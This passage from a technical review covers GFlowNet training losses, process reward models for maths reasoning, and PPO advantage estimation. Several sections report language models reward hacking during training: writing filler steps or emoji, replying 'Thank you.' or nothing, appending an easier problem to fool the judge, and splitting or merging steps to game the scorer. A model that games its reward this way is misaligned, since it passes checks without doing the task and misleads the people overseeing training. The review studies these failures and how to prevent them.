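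That comparison understates the importance of late steps. Only about one trajectory in 1,000 takes that particular last step, so an average over sampled trajectories already counts it less. If one of the two last steps from every unfinished object had the same imbalance, the error would again be 4.5%.

Da Silva and colleagues also tried weighting the steps by dividing each step's squared residual by the number of finished objects still reachable after it. In the tree, this gives the last step about half of the total weight and the first step about 0.1%, even though an imbalance can do the most damage in the early steps. They wanted to stop any one part of the trajectory from dominating the loss, and in two of their four tasks the early steps had by far the largest losses at the start of training. The weighting probably also helps because a local loss uses the true reward only at the end,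 so correcting the last estimates first gives the earlier steps more accurate targets.

The weighted loss converged faster than plain detailed balance at building evolutionary trees and choosing sets, and did about as well on sequences and a hypergrid. It matched or beat trajectory balance on some of the tasks. So part of the disadvantage of local losses may come from how the steps are averaged, which is much easier to change than the horizon.

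Some imbalances remain whichever loss is used. Many GFlowNets that build graphs use graph neural networks, and da Silva and colleagues constructed cases where such a network can't distinguish two actions that should have different probabilities. Including the states that each action leads to in the network's input solves some of these cases.

### What a loss of 0.01 rules out

Hu and colleagues proved a more general guarantee in October 2026. It covers flow matching, detailed balance and trajectory balance, and it uses the average loss that a training run actually reports. It bounds the *symmetric KL divergence*, a measure of mismatch that is zero when two distributions are equal and has no upper limit. For a sense of scale, sampling two objects with probabilities of 75% and 25% when the target is 25% and 75% gives a value of 1.1. Their Theorem 3.2 is

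symmetric KL ≤ c × √(2 × coverage ratio × loss)

The loss is half the mean squared residual. The coverage ratio is 1 when training samples each step or trajectory in proportion to how much it could contribute to the mismatch, and it grows when training undersamples some of them. The constant c is at most 2 for trajectory balance. For detailed balance it is at most 2H, where H is the maximum number of steps, because errors can occur at up to H steps in each trajectory.

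The proof starts from Hu and colleagues' formula, which expresses a trajectory's log probability ratio as the sum of its residuals plus a constant. Comparing the two distributions in both directions cancels the constant, and a standard inequality then bounds the remaining residuals in terms of their mean square.

In a task with 120 steps, a detailed balance loss of 0.01 and a coverage ratio of 1, if all the residuals have the same magnitude, it is about 0.14, because the loss is half the squared residual. The trajectory loss for the same network then depends on the signs of the residuals.

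| Residuals along each trajectory | Step loss | Bound from step loss | Trajectory loss | Bound from trajectory loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the same sign | 0.01 | 33.9 | 144 | 33.9 |
| Independent | 0.01 | 33.9 | 1.2 | 3.1 |

When the residuals have the same sign, they add up to about 17, so the trajectory loss, which is half the square of that sum, is 144. Trajectory balance then gives exactly the same guarantee as detailed balance, a bound of 33.9, which is practically no guarantee at all. But anyone watching the trajectory loss would see 144 and know that something might be badly wrong, while a step loss of 0.01 looks fine in both rows. Training still has to remove the error that the trajectory loss reveals.

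Even the aligned case may be harmless, because a sum that is the same on every trajectory doesn't affect the samples.

Lei, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Stable GFlowNets with Probabilistic Guarantees*, had found a similar pattern using the largest residual instead of the average. If no trajectory residual exceeds c in size, the total variation distance is at most 1 − exp(−2c). If no single-step residual exceeds c and paths have at most L steps, the limit is 1 − exp(−2Lc). For c = 0.01 and L = 120, these limits are 2% and 91%.

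Keeping a whole trajectory's residual within 0.01 is far stricter than keeping each step's residual within 0.01, so those figures don't show that trajectory balance is 45 times safer. If 120 step residuals of 0.01 all have the same sign, the trajectory residual is 1.2, and the trajectory limit is also 91%.

Large tasks have too many trajectories to check, so Lei and colleagues also derived a guarantee from samples. If 1,000 trajectories drawn from the model and 1,000 built backwards from samples of the target distribution all have residuals of at most 0.05, then, with 95% confidence, the total variation distance is at most about 11%. The second set requires samples from the target, but people train GFlowNets because they can't sample from it. In practice, Lei and colleagues start from a store of high-reward objects found during training, so the guarantee covers only those objects.

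The theory gives little reason to expect the three losses to improve at fundamentally different rates. Hu and colleagues proved that, for all three, the mismatch falls at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of updates, down to a floor that depends on what the network can represent. The constants can still differ a lot, and the proof assumes good coverage and well-behaved gradients, which nobody has established for large neural networks.

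### Paths that training never visits

Coverage is harder for trajectory balance than for per-step losses because there are far more paths than steps. The 64 × 64 hypergrid has 12,160 possible steps, counting the choice to stop at each position, but about 6 × 10^36 paths to its far corner alone. A training run can visit every step many times while sampling only a tiny fraction of the paths. What is learned about a step on one path also applies to every other path that uses it.

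With independent residuals, the bound was 3.1 for trajectory balance and 33.9 for detailed balance. The coverage ratio is under the square root in the bound, so trajectory balance loses this advantage if trajectory coverage is 120 times worse than step coverage. That seems quite possible on a large grid with poor exploration.

Text written from left to right is different because only one path leads to each complete text. Each text therefore has its own last step, so covering all the steps is no easier than covering all the trajectories. A neural network can still generalise between similar texts, but the bound doesn't include that effect.

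The average loss can also fall without the errors being corrected. Dall'Antonia, Csillag and Mesquita (2026), in *Rethinking GFlowNet Training*, point out that the loss can be reduced either by correcting the errors on sampled trajectories or by no longer sampling the trajectories that have errors. Standard training holds the sampling distribution fixed during each update, so it uses only the first method. An update that also accounted for changes in the sampling would reward the policy for avoiding trajectories with errors.

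Dall'Antonia and colleagues reversed this second effect. They added a push towards trajectories the policy produces too rarely, in proportion to the size of the error. They added no such push for trajectories it produces too often, because sampling those more would increase the error. On standard benchmarks, their method converged faster and explored better than ordinary trajectory balance.

### When a nearly correct sampler has a huge loss

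A large loss is also an unreliable sign of a poor sampler. Lei and colleagues consider a sampler that is correct for every object except one, whose reward has just risen from almost nothing. Suppose there are 1,024 objects, all now with a reward of 1, and the flow to that one object is still a millionth of what it should be. Only about 0.1% of the probability is misplaced, but when exploration reaches that object, the squared residual is (log 0.000001)², or about 191.

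The figure is the same for flow matching, detailed balance, trajectory balance and SubTB, because the whole error lies on one step and a longer stretch contains no other errors to cancel it. Lei and colleagues identify this as a cause of the loss spikes that interrupt GFlowNet training. This form of instability has little to do with whether a loss is local.

Their remedy is to add the same amount to the numerator and denominator of the ratio before taking the logarithm. Adding 0.01 in this example reduces the squared residual from 191 to about 21. However, this makes the loss less sensitive to errors in flows that are small compared with the added amount, and their guarantee weakens as the total added flow grows. They therefore adjust the amount for each trajectory, adding none where the residual is already small. In their experiments, this made training steadier and helped the network keep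 more of the high-reward objects.

### Scoring unfinished objects

The usual local losses are slow because information about the reward enters only at the last step. Pan, Malkin and colleagues (2023), in *Better Training of GFlowNets with Local Credit and Incomplete Trajectories*, removed that restriction for tasks where unfinished objects can also have a score. If R(s) is the score of a partial object, they write its flow as

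F(s) = R(s) × F̃(s)

so the network has to learn only F̃(s), which depends on how the reward will change from here on. They call this a *forward-looking* GFlowNet. The detailed balance residual becomes

log [F̃(s) P_F(s′|s)] − log [F̃(s′) P_B(s|s′)] − [log R(s′) − log R(s)]

The last bracket is the change in log score on this step. If adding a fragment multiplies a molecule's score by 5, log 5 enters the residual at that step, so training doesn't have to propagate that information back from the finished molecule.

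Scoring a partial object highly adds no extra reward, because the changes in score along a path sum to the log reward of the finished object. Pan and colleagues proved that a policy with zero loss still samples in proportion to the final reward. Intermediate scores have no effect on trajectory balance, because they cancel over a complete path and leave the ordinary trajectory loss.

Pan and colleagues first tested the method on the task of building sets from 30, 80 or 100 available elements, each of which adds a fixed, known amount to the log reward. The forward-looking version of detailed balance found better sets than ordinary detailed balance, trajectory balance or SubTB, and its lead grew with the size of the task. Trajectory balance got worse on the larger sets, which Pan and colleagues attribute to variance.

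They then cut every trajectory off at a random point before the end, so the training data contained no finished sets. The forward-looking loss did almost as well as it had with complete trajectories. Trajectory balance can't train on such data because it needs the final reward.

The set task is close to a best case for the method, because each element's contribution is independent of the others. The molecule task is a better test. The model that predicts how well a finished molecule binds to a protein was also used to score unfinished molecules. Training was again faster with the forward-looking loss than with detailed balance or trajectory balance, and the correlation between a molecule's log probability and its log reward was higher.

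A poor partial score wouldn't change the correct solution, but it could make it harder to reach. Hu and colleagues point out that if every state has its own table entry, the score only shifts each log flow by a fixed amount. The score then works like an initial guess, which may be good or bad.

### A critic trained on partial trajectories

SubTB(λ) trains the policy and the flow estimates together. *Evaluating GFlowNet from Partial Episodes for Stable and Flexible Policy-Based Training* (Niu, Wu and Qian, 2026) introduced Sub-EB, which uses a similar loss to train only a critic. The critic estimates how far the policy's continuations from each state are from the target distribution. Each round updates the critic while the policy stays fixed, then uses the critic to improve the policy.

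Earlier methods of this kind trained the critic with a version of TD(λ), which learns about a state only from what happens after it. Sub-EB uses every stretch of a trajectory, so its estimate for a state also depends on what happened before that state. Niu and colleagues compared the two on three hypergrids, with five runs of each.

| Grid | Longest path, in moves | Sub-EB compared with the TD(λ) critic |
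|---|---|---|
| 256 × 256 | 510 | Faster and more stable, similar final error |
| 128 × 128 × 128 | 381 | Faster and more stable, similar final error |
| 64 × 64 × 64 | 189 | Almost the same throughout |

The gain appears where the paths are longest. Niu and colleagues attribute it to the grid's side length, which sets the distance between high-reward corners, but the experiment can't separate this effect from that of path length. On the 256 × 256 grid, both kinds of critic also beat SubTB(λ) in its usual form.

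On the grids, the longer stretches mainly made training faster and more consistent, and hardly changed the final results. On a larger task, finding plausible networks of cause and effect among 10 or 15 variables, Sub-EB achieved a higher average reward than the TD(λ) critic and SubTB(λ), with similar diversity.

In principle, Sub-EB has a weakness that most GFlowNet losses avoid. Until the policy is correct, the residuals vary with the sampled action even when the critic is exactly right, so squaring them should bring back the bias that Baird's double sampling removes. This bias should shrink as the policy approaches the target, where all the residuals can be zero at once.

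Researchers have applied similar ideas to language models trained as GFlowNets. *Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training* (Wang, Lu and Wang, 2026) attributes part of the decline in these models' variety to weak credit assignment for the first words of a text, so many outputs begin the same way. Its training loss uses stretches of text that all start at the first word, and carries the final reward back to each stretch.

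### Paths that can loop

Everything so far assumes that a path never returns to an earlier state. This holds for an agent that only adds pieces, but not for a Rubik's cube, where any move can be undone. On graphs with cycles, trajectories can be arbitrarily long, and the balance losses can make them longer.

If 1 litre of flow enters a state and 2 litres leave it, the squared log ratio is (log 1/2)², or 0.48. If another 10 litres circulate through the state in a loop, the flows become 11 and 12, and the squared log ratio falls to 0.008, although the flows still differ by 1 litre. Adding more circulating flow reduces the loss further, while the policy spends a growing share of its steps in the loop.

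*Revisiting Non-Acyclic GFlowNets in Discrete Environments* (Morozov, Maksimov and colleagues, 2025) explains that Brunswic and colleagues had earlier called a loss *stable* if adding flow around a cycle can never reduce it. By that definition, flow matching, detailed balance and trajectory balance are all unstable, so using the whole trajectory does not make a loss stable.

One solution is to penalise the difference between the two flows instead of their log ratio. In the example, adding the extra flow leaves the difference at 1 litre, so circulation no longer lowers the loss. The stable version of detailed balance does this, and also penalises errors more heavily at states with large flows.

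Morozov and colleagues found that the problem matters only if the network learns its backward policy. If the backward policy is fixed and gives every possible step some probability, only one forward policy is correct, and its expected path length is finite. If the backward policy is learned, many forward policies are correct, and some of them produce very long paths. Morozov and colleagues proved that the solution with the least total flow also has the shortest expected path, so they added a penalty on flow to the loss. In some of their experiments, training with an unstable loss and this penalty gave more accurate sampling than training with a stable loss.

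## Process reward models, from choosing answers to training, 2022 to 2026

Errors in TD residuals and balance losses can cancel along a trajectory because neighbouring terms share an estimate. An ordinary PRM's scores don't share estimates in this way, so users have to choose how to combine them, and that choice causes many of the problems with PRMs. Researchers first used PRMs to choose among finished solutions to maths problems, where they usually did at least as well as outcome reward models (ORMs), which judge solutions by their final result. Training on the same scores was often unstable, which here mostly means reward hacking, sometimes followed by a sudden collapse in accuracy.

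### Marking the first mistake

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback. It used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. People read a language model's solutions and marked the first major mistake, meaning a step that was false or that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. Steps before the mistake counted as correct, and that step and all later ones counted as incorrect. This produced 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions. The labelling was difficult even for simple arithmetic, and the researchers threw out about 20% of the data because annotators disagreed too often or the problem was ambiguous.

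The ORM needed no annotators because a program can compare a final answer with the reference answer. It learned to predict after every step whether the solution would reach the correct answer, so it was much like a critic trained on Monte Carlo returns.

For each test problem, the language model wrote 96 solutions, and the researchers compared three ways of choosing one.

| Way of choosing | Wrong final answer | Faulty steps despite a right answer |
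|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |

With 1,319 test problems, each final-answer figure has a standard error of about one percentage point, so the PRM's lead over the ORM could easily be due to chance. The figures for faulty steps are even less certain. The ORM's 4.4% would be 0.6% if both annotators had to find a mistake, and 8.3% if one was enough.

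The two models were also less different than their names suggest. Uesato and colleagues had few step labels, so they started the PRM from the ORM's trained parameters. The ORM's predictions agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the outcome labels it was trained on, though the researchers warn that this may be specific to GSM8K.

In 2023 OpenAI repeated the comparison on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reports that the PRM did significantly better, even when judged only by final answers. In the largest experiments the two reward models had different training sets, so it's hard to tell how much of the gap came from the kind of label. The labels were also expensive. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) point out in *ScalePRM* that 800,000 of them covered only 12,000 problems.

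### Labels without annotators

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced the annotators with sampling. To label a step, they had a language model complete the solution eight times from that point. If any attempt reached the right answer, the step counted as good. A softer label is the fraction of attempts that succeeded.

These labels measure whether a model can still succeed from a given point, which isn't the same as whether the step is correct. Suppose a step is wrong, but the model recovers 5% of the time. The chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95^8, or 34%, so about a third of such steps get a good label. If a step is right but the rest of the problem is so hard that the model succeeds only 10% of the time, all eight attempts fail 43% of the time, and the step gets a bad label. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are noisy but found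 them good enough to train a useful PRM.

They scored each solution by its worst step and, from 256 solutions per problem, picked the one with the highest score. The table shows the accuracy of the chosen solutions for three language models.

| Model writing the solutions | GSM8K: ORM | GSM8K: PRM | MATH500: ORM | MATH500: PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B | 91.8 | 93.2 | 40.4 | 44.5 |
| LLemma-34B | 90.0 | 90.9 | 43.7 | 46.0 |
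| DeepSeek-67B | 92.6 | 93.3 | 45.3 | 47.0 |

The PRM did better in all six comparisons, with larger margins on MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, than on GSM8K. Wang and colleagues suggest that GSM8K solutions have fewer steps, so judging them as a whole works well enough. That would also explain why Uesato and colleagues found so little difference.

Automatic labelling made much larger datasets possible. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) describes a search that produced 1.5 million step labels from 12,000 problems. But adding more labels doesn't remove the noise in them. In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that labels from sampled continuations are often worse than human ones.

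On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error in a solution, a PRM from the *Math-Shepherd* project scores 31.5 out of 100, while one trained on OpenAI's human labels scores 56.5. But the second PRM also has a base model designed for maths, so the labels account for only part of the gap.

Rahman and colleagues labelled steps without annotators or reference answers by having a language model check each step 16 times and taking the majority verdict. The resulting PRM scored 67.5 on ProcessBench. It beat a PRM whose labels came from a checker that could see the right answer, because that checker tended to approve flawed steps when the final answer was right. When the researchers labelled 788 steps themselves, the majority verdicts matched their labels 89% of the time. If the disagreements were independent, all ten labels in a ten-step solution would be right less than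 a third of the time.

### Choosing puts less pressure on the scorer

A PRM trained on noisy labels can still be good at choosing solutions, because it only ranks those the language model has already written. Suppose the language model writes a certain kind of worthless solution once in 100,000 attempts, and the PRM gives it the highest possible score. A set of 256 solutions has about a 0.3% chance of including one, so the PRM's error rarely affects the choice.

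In training, the same flaw can ruin the language model, because each update moves it towards whatever the scorer overrates, whereas choosing among answers leaves it unchanged. In the *Stop Summation* experiments (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025), the model wrote 512 solutions per update, so it would produce a worthless one roughly every 200 updates. Each time, training would make that solution and others like it more likely. Once such solutions made up one in 1,000, nine doublings would bring them to half of all solutions.

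Some early training resembled repeated answer selection. Uesato and colleagues had a language model write 96 candidates, picked the best with a reward model, trained the language model to imitate the winners, and repeated this up to five times. Neither the version with a process reward model nor the one with an outcome reward model collapsed, and their final-answer errors were 12.9% and 12.7%, respectively.

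In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang and colleagues also used the PRM's score as a reward after every step. One model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 77.9% to 84.1%, compared with 81.8% when an ORM gave one reward at the end. On MATH it rose from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% with the ORM. These were real gains, but they were measured against a learned ORM, not against rewards based on checked answers. Sequences were also limited to 512 tokens (words or parts of words), which left little room for the padding that caused trouble later.

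### When filler pays better than the right answer

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked whether a learned reward model could add anything to a check of the final answer, which already worked as a reward. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model and tested it on MATH.

| Training reward | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 24.9% |
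| Checked answer | 30.6% |
| Checked answer + ORM | 30.6% |
| Checked answer + PRM, after 1 pass through the data | 11.2% |
| Checked answer + PRM with normalised scores, after 2 passes | 29.7% |
| Checked answer + PRM with normalised scores, after 5 passes | 12.4% |

The ORM made no difference, probably because it only predicts what the answer check already measures. The PRM made the model much worse than it had been before any training, and normalising the scores only delayed the decline.

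The model had learned to write filler. When asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, it produced steps such as "Understand pattern" (scored 0.98), "Find known numbers" (0.97) and "Establish formula" (0.96), without doing any of these things. Later steps were single words or emoji that still earned small positive scores, bringing the total to more than 146.

In this set-up, a correct answer added 5 to the reward and each step added up to 1, so six filler steps scored at 0.9 each added 5.4, more than a correct answer did.

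The labels made it almost inevitable that the PRM would reward filler. Gao and colleagues labelled steps by sampling eight continuations, as Wang and colleagues had for *Math-Shepherd*. If the model could solve the problem before a filler step, it can usually still solve it afterwards, so the filler gets a good label. A PRM that gives filler a high score is therefore predicting its labels correctly, and the mistake is adding up its scores.

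### Sum, average, minimum or product

People have combined step scores in at least four ways. Cheng and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning normally sums them, while people choosing among solutions usually take the minimum. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) multiplies them, treating each score as the probability that the step is correct. The table compares these rules on five invented solutions.

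| Solution | Sum | Average | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three sound steps, each scored 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.73 |
| Twenty filler steps, each scored 0.6 | 12 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.00004 |
| Two sound steps at 0.9 and a wrong one at 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.63 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| The same, plus 17 filler steps at 0.9 | 17.2 | 0.86 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| One empty but harmless remark, scored 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

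The sum ranks twenty filler steps above three sound ones, and the minimum reverses that order. The average also ranks this pair correctly, but filler can offset a wrong step's low score, as the fourth row shows. Adding a step can't raise the minimum or the product, so padding never helps with either. However, all three alternatives to the sum rank the empty remark above the sound solution, because a solution with very few steps has few chances to lose points. The product penalizes long solutions especially heavily. Twenty steps scored at 0.95 multiply to only 0.36, even if every step is right.

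### A collapse at step 25

Cheng and colleagues compared the sum with the minimum in training. They trained their PRM on OpenAI's human labels. When they used it to choose one of 1,024 solutions to each MATH problem, it chose a correct one 62.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for a majority vote.

Training a 7-billion-parameter maths model on this PRM with summed scores collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the average score on five maths benchmarks was around 30, below the original model's 39.5. Checking the answers to a tenth of the problems didn't prevent the collapse.

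One training example shows how it began. The solution opened with three planning steps, followed by six working steps, some of them wrong. The PRM gave the planning steps high scores, which is reasonable because a plan contains little that can be false. It gave the wrong steps negative scores. Summing the scores therefore made planning more likely and working less likely, and the model learned to plan without solving anything.

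When the return is based on the lowest step score, every step up to and including the worst one gets that score as its return, and later steps get zero. In practice, Cheng and colleagues used a smooth version that puts nearly all the weight on the lowest score. For scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the 0.1 gets about 3,000 times the weight of each 0.9. The return therefore can't exceed the highest possible step score, however long the solution is.

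Training with the minimum stayed stable for more than 200 steps and reached a given accuracy on MATH in about 30% of the steps needed with checked answers alone. Around step 270, PRM scores rose while the share of right answers fell sharply. The model had started to reply "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or to give an empty reply. The PRM reads from left to right, so its score for "Thank you." couldn't account for the lack of a solution after it. This failure, shown in the last row of the table above, happened in every run that used only PRM scores.

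Checking the answers to a tenth of the problems prevented this failure when the scores were combined by taking their minimum. In another run, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the PRM scores while still checking some answers. At step 361 the answer checker began to accept long, highly repetitive solutions as correct, and by step 365 training had collapsed. A rule that checks only the final answer can therefore also help destabilise training.

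Cheng and colleagues note that the developers of DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model, listed PRMs among their unsuccessful attempts. They also cite the DeepSeek-R1 report on the risk that a policy will hack rewards generated by a neural network. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, add that a step has no standard definition, which is a more basic difficulty. If the policy decides where its steps begin and end, it can exploit any reward that depends on the number of steps.

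### Step rewards that telescope

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out in 1999 how to add step rewards without changing which policy is best. In their method, *potential-based shaping*, the designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds this to the reward for each step:

γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)

Without discounting, these added rewards telescope as TD residuals do. If the potential is zero once the task has ended, they sum to −Φ(s_0). That total is the same for every trajectory from the same starting state, so it doesn't change how policies rank.

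Suppose the potential is an estimate of the chance of solving a maths problem, and a right answer earns 1. The estimate starts at 0.5, and three sound steps raise it to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, earning 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Submitting a right answer then earns 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, while submitting a wrong one earns −0.9. Twenty filler steps that leave the estimate at 0.9 earn nothing. If a filler step wrongly raises the estimate to 0.95, it earns 0.05, but submitting the answer then earns 0.05 less.

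With this potential, the shaped reward is the TD residual from the first section, with the estimated chance of success as V. The forward-looking GFlowNets in the previous section and Tao and colleagues' rewards for tool calls rely on the same cancellation. As with the GFlowNet scores, a bad potential doesn't change which policy is best, but it can make that policy harder to find.

The potential has to return to zero at the end. Otherwise, the total reward includes the potential of the final state, and the policy can increase that total by finishing with a wrong answer that the estimator scores highly.

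One of Gao and colleagues' remedies, called Delta, is similar. It rewards each step with its PRM score minus the next step's score, and gives the last step no PRM reward. The rewards from any step onwards then add up to that step's score, plus the reward for a right answer, however many steps follow. Delta doesn't have the full guarantee, because the total for a solution still includes the score of its first step. A policy can gain by opening with a step the PRM scores highly, but by at most 1, compared with 5 for a right answer.

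Their other remedy, Clip, subtracts a threshold from every score and sets any positive result to zero. With a threshold of 0.9, a filler step scored 0.6 gets a reward of -0.3, and a good step scored 0.9 or higher gets zero. The researchers also tested two older remedies, a fixed penalty per step and dividing by length, on artificially padded solutions. With either one, some kinds of padding could still score higher than the original solution.

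### Are outcome labels harder to learn from?

The failures so far come from learned scores. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) compared perfectly accurate step labels with perfectly accurate outcome labels. They proved that the difference in useful information is smaller than people had assumed.

Their learner has n recorded trajectories of H steps each. Every step has a true reward, but the data include only the total for each trajectory. The learner searches a set of candidate reward functions for the one whose step rewards, summed over each trajectory, best match these totals. It can then label every step with that function and use any method designed for step rewards.

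This works because different trajectories share steps. If runs that reproduce a bug before editing the code have higher totals than similar runs that don't, the best-fitting function will assign some reward to reproducing the bug. The totals don't always determine how to split credit between two steps, but if the two always occur together, the split doesn't affect any total.

For any policy, the error in its predicted total reward is, with probability at least 1 − p, at most a constant times

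H^{3/2} × √(C × log(N/p) / n)

where N is the number of candidate functions, one of which must be the true one. C measures *coverage*. It is the largest ratio between how often the policy takes some action in some state and how often the recorded data does.

People had expected the bound to need coverage of whole trajectories, which is far harder to get. Suppose there are 20 steps with two actions each, the actions in the data were chosen at random, and the new policy always takes the first action. The new policy's one trajectory makes up about one in a million of those in the data, so the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability in the data is about a million. If the state is just the step number, the same ratio for single actions is only 2.

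This advantage disappears for language models, as it did for GFlowNets that generate sequences from left to right. Each text has its own last step, so both ratios are a million. Learning from step labels normally requires the same coverage of states and actions, so the theorem still gives no reason to expect outcome labels to be much worse. But neither kind of label has a useful guarantee unless the new policy stays close to the one that produced the data.

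The result also allows outcome labels to be worse by "polynomial factors in horizon", which can be large. To keep the bound constant, the number of trajectories must grow as H³, where H is the number of steps, so going from 10 steps to 100 could require 1,000 times as many. The actual increase may be much smaller, since the bound is an upper limit. The theorem also assumes an ideal fit to a fixed dataset, so it doesn't cover noisy gradients or a policy that hasn't yet produced a correct answer.

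Jia and colleagues conclude that any practical gap between the two kinds of supervision probably comes from the algorithms. The collapses above fit this view, since changing only how the scores were combined delayed collapse from step 25 to step 270.

They also proved that the *advantage function* of any policy is an ideal step reward. The advantage is the expected return after an action minus the expected return before the policy chose it. When a language model adds text, the next state is certain, so the advantage equals the shaped reward from the worked example, with that policy's true chance of success as the potential. The result holds for any policy because shaping works with any potential.

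Rewarding each action with the expected return after it, without subtracting anything, can lead to a worse policy. The softer *Math-Shepherd* label estimates this expected return. A model with a 90% chance of solving a problem could write twenty filler steps and receive 0.9 for each, or 18 in total.

### Appended, inflated and merged steps

Hacking still occurred with a more capable judge. Rahman and colleagues used language models as PRMs, which gave a verdict on each step and then on the whole solution. One version, PRM-CoT, also generated an explanation before each verdict. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter maths model, wrote 16 solutions to each problem.

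The first design used only the PRM's final verdict as the reward. Within 50 to 100 training steps, the reward reached its maximum and accuracy on test problems fell to almost zero. The policy had learned to attempt the problem, fail, and then append a different problem that it could solve. The PRM took the whole text as input and scored the solution to the appended problem as correct. With an ORM trained on the same data, training also collapsed, but not until about step 400, so the weakness wasn't specific to scoring steps.

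Rahman and colleagues stopped this by allowing only one answer and no text after it. They then tried to use the step verdicts as well.

One reward gave 40% weight to the fraction of steps marked correct and 60% to the final verdict. The policy learned to split simple arithmetic into many steps. A problem that took 19 steps at training step 80 took 39 by training step 270. If the PRM marks two steps wrong in both versions, the longer one's reward is only about 0.02 higher. But the training method, GRPO, compares the 16 solutions to each problem and divides the differences in their rewards by the spread within the group. When all 16 get the same final verdict, their rewards differ only in the fraction of steps marked correct, and GRPO scales up these small differences.

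Another reward gave each step +1 or −1, divided by the number of steps in the solution. A correct step in a ten-step solution earned 0.1, while a solution written as a single step could earn 1, and the policy soon put everything into one step.

Replacing the PRM with the policy's own majority answer didn't work either. After 150 training steps, the policy had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

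*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists similar behaviour across the literature, including overly short steps, meaningless repetition and reasoning that never solves the problem. *VeriGate* (2026) describes PRMs as problematic as the main reward for this reason. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) suggests replacing the learned judge with programmed checks on each step. This works only where a program can define a valid step.

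### Where PRMs improved training

Several groups nevertheless got better results with a PRM than with checked answers alone. Each row below has its own benchmarks or base model, so only the two scores within a row are comparable.

| Study | How the PRM entered the reward | With PRM | Checked answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Clip and Delta, plus checked answers | 31.4 | 30.6 |
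| Cheng and colleagues | Minimum, no checked answers | 49.3 | 48.3 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Minimum, plus checked answers for 10% of problems | 53.3 | 48.3 |
| Rahman and colleagues | Final verdict, without explanations | 44.1 | 43.9 |
| Rahman and colleagues | Final verdict, with explanations | 47.4 | 43.9 |

In all five rows, the reward for a complete solution has an upper limit that padding can't raise. The failed designs either had no such limit or let the policy raise its reward by changing the number of steps.

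Some of these gains are less certain than they look. Gao and colleagues' 0.9-point gain is within the sampling error of a 5,000-problem test, although they saw similar improvements on nearly all the other models they tried. In Cheng and colleagues' best result, 4.5 of the 5 points come from a single 40-problem contest. The same combination also won by 3.8 and 2.7 points on two other base models, where the gains were less concentrated. Cheng and colleagues also report results from the best checkpoint of each run, which hides any later collapse.

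Rahman and colleagues' 3.5-point gain is better supported. The gain was about 3.7 points when they averaged 16 attempts at each problem instead of scoring one. Rewards assigned by coin flip produced no improvement, so the gain didn't come from training on an arbitrary reward signal.

PRM-CoT's winning reward is a single yes or no for the whole solution. Checking the final answer also gives a single yes or no, so denser feedback can't explain why PRM-CoT did better. The two signals differ only in which solutions they approve. PRM-CoT can reject a right answer reached by bad reasoning, which an answer check can't do. It may also have passed on some of the ability of the larger model that produced its training labels. The result is good evidence for using a judge that reads the steps, but it provides little evidence about rewarding each step separately.

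Rahman and colleagues' strongest evidence for step-level credit comes from a method that adds no reward for steps. It starts from a right-or-wrong verdict on the whole solution, then cancels the credit for wrong steps in correct solutions and the blame for correct steps in wrong ones. This method scored 44.0 across three benchmarks, compared with 41.1 for the final verdict alone. But without a penalty on the number of steps, the policy wrote longer and longer solutions, and the PRM missed most of the errors in them, so the method had little left to cancel.

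A fixed PRM also becomes less reliable as the policy's solutions move away from those the PRM was trained on. *rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore alternates between updating the PRM and the policy. The PRM learns to score expert solutions above the policy's own failed attempts, so new kinds of failure become training examples for it. Its updates use the average of its scores over each solution instead of their sum, to limit reward hacking. On maths and coding tasks, the method performed as well as training on checked outcomes, but it needed expert solutions.

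## Critics and whole-response losses for language models, 2024 to 2026

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method from 2017, gets its step-by-step signal from a critic instead of a PRM. It became the default way to train language models on human feedback. When researchers applied it to long chains of reasoning, training could collapse, and many switched to methods that use only the result of the whole response. In this work, "less stable" mainly means either that a biased critic skews the policy's updates or that a whole-response signal is too noisy, especially when an older version of the model wrote the responses.

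### A thousand tokens from the reward

PPO treats each token as an action. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the reward usually arrives only after the last token. To decide whether a token should become more likely, PPO estimates its advantage, or how much it changes the expected return. The usual estimator is *generalized advantage estimation* (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, developed to train simulated robots to walk:

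Â_t = δ_t + γλ δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² δ_{t+2} + …

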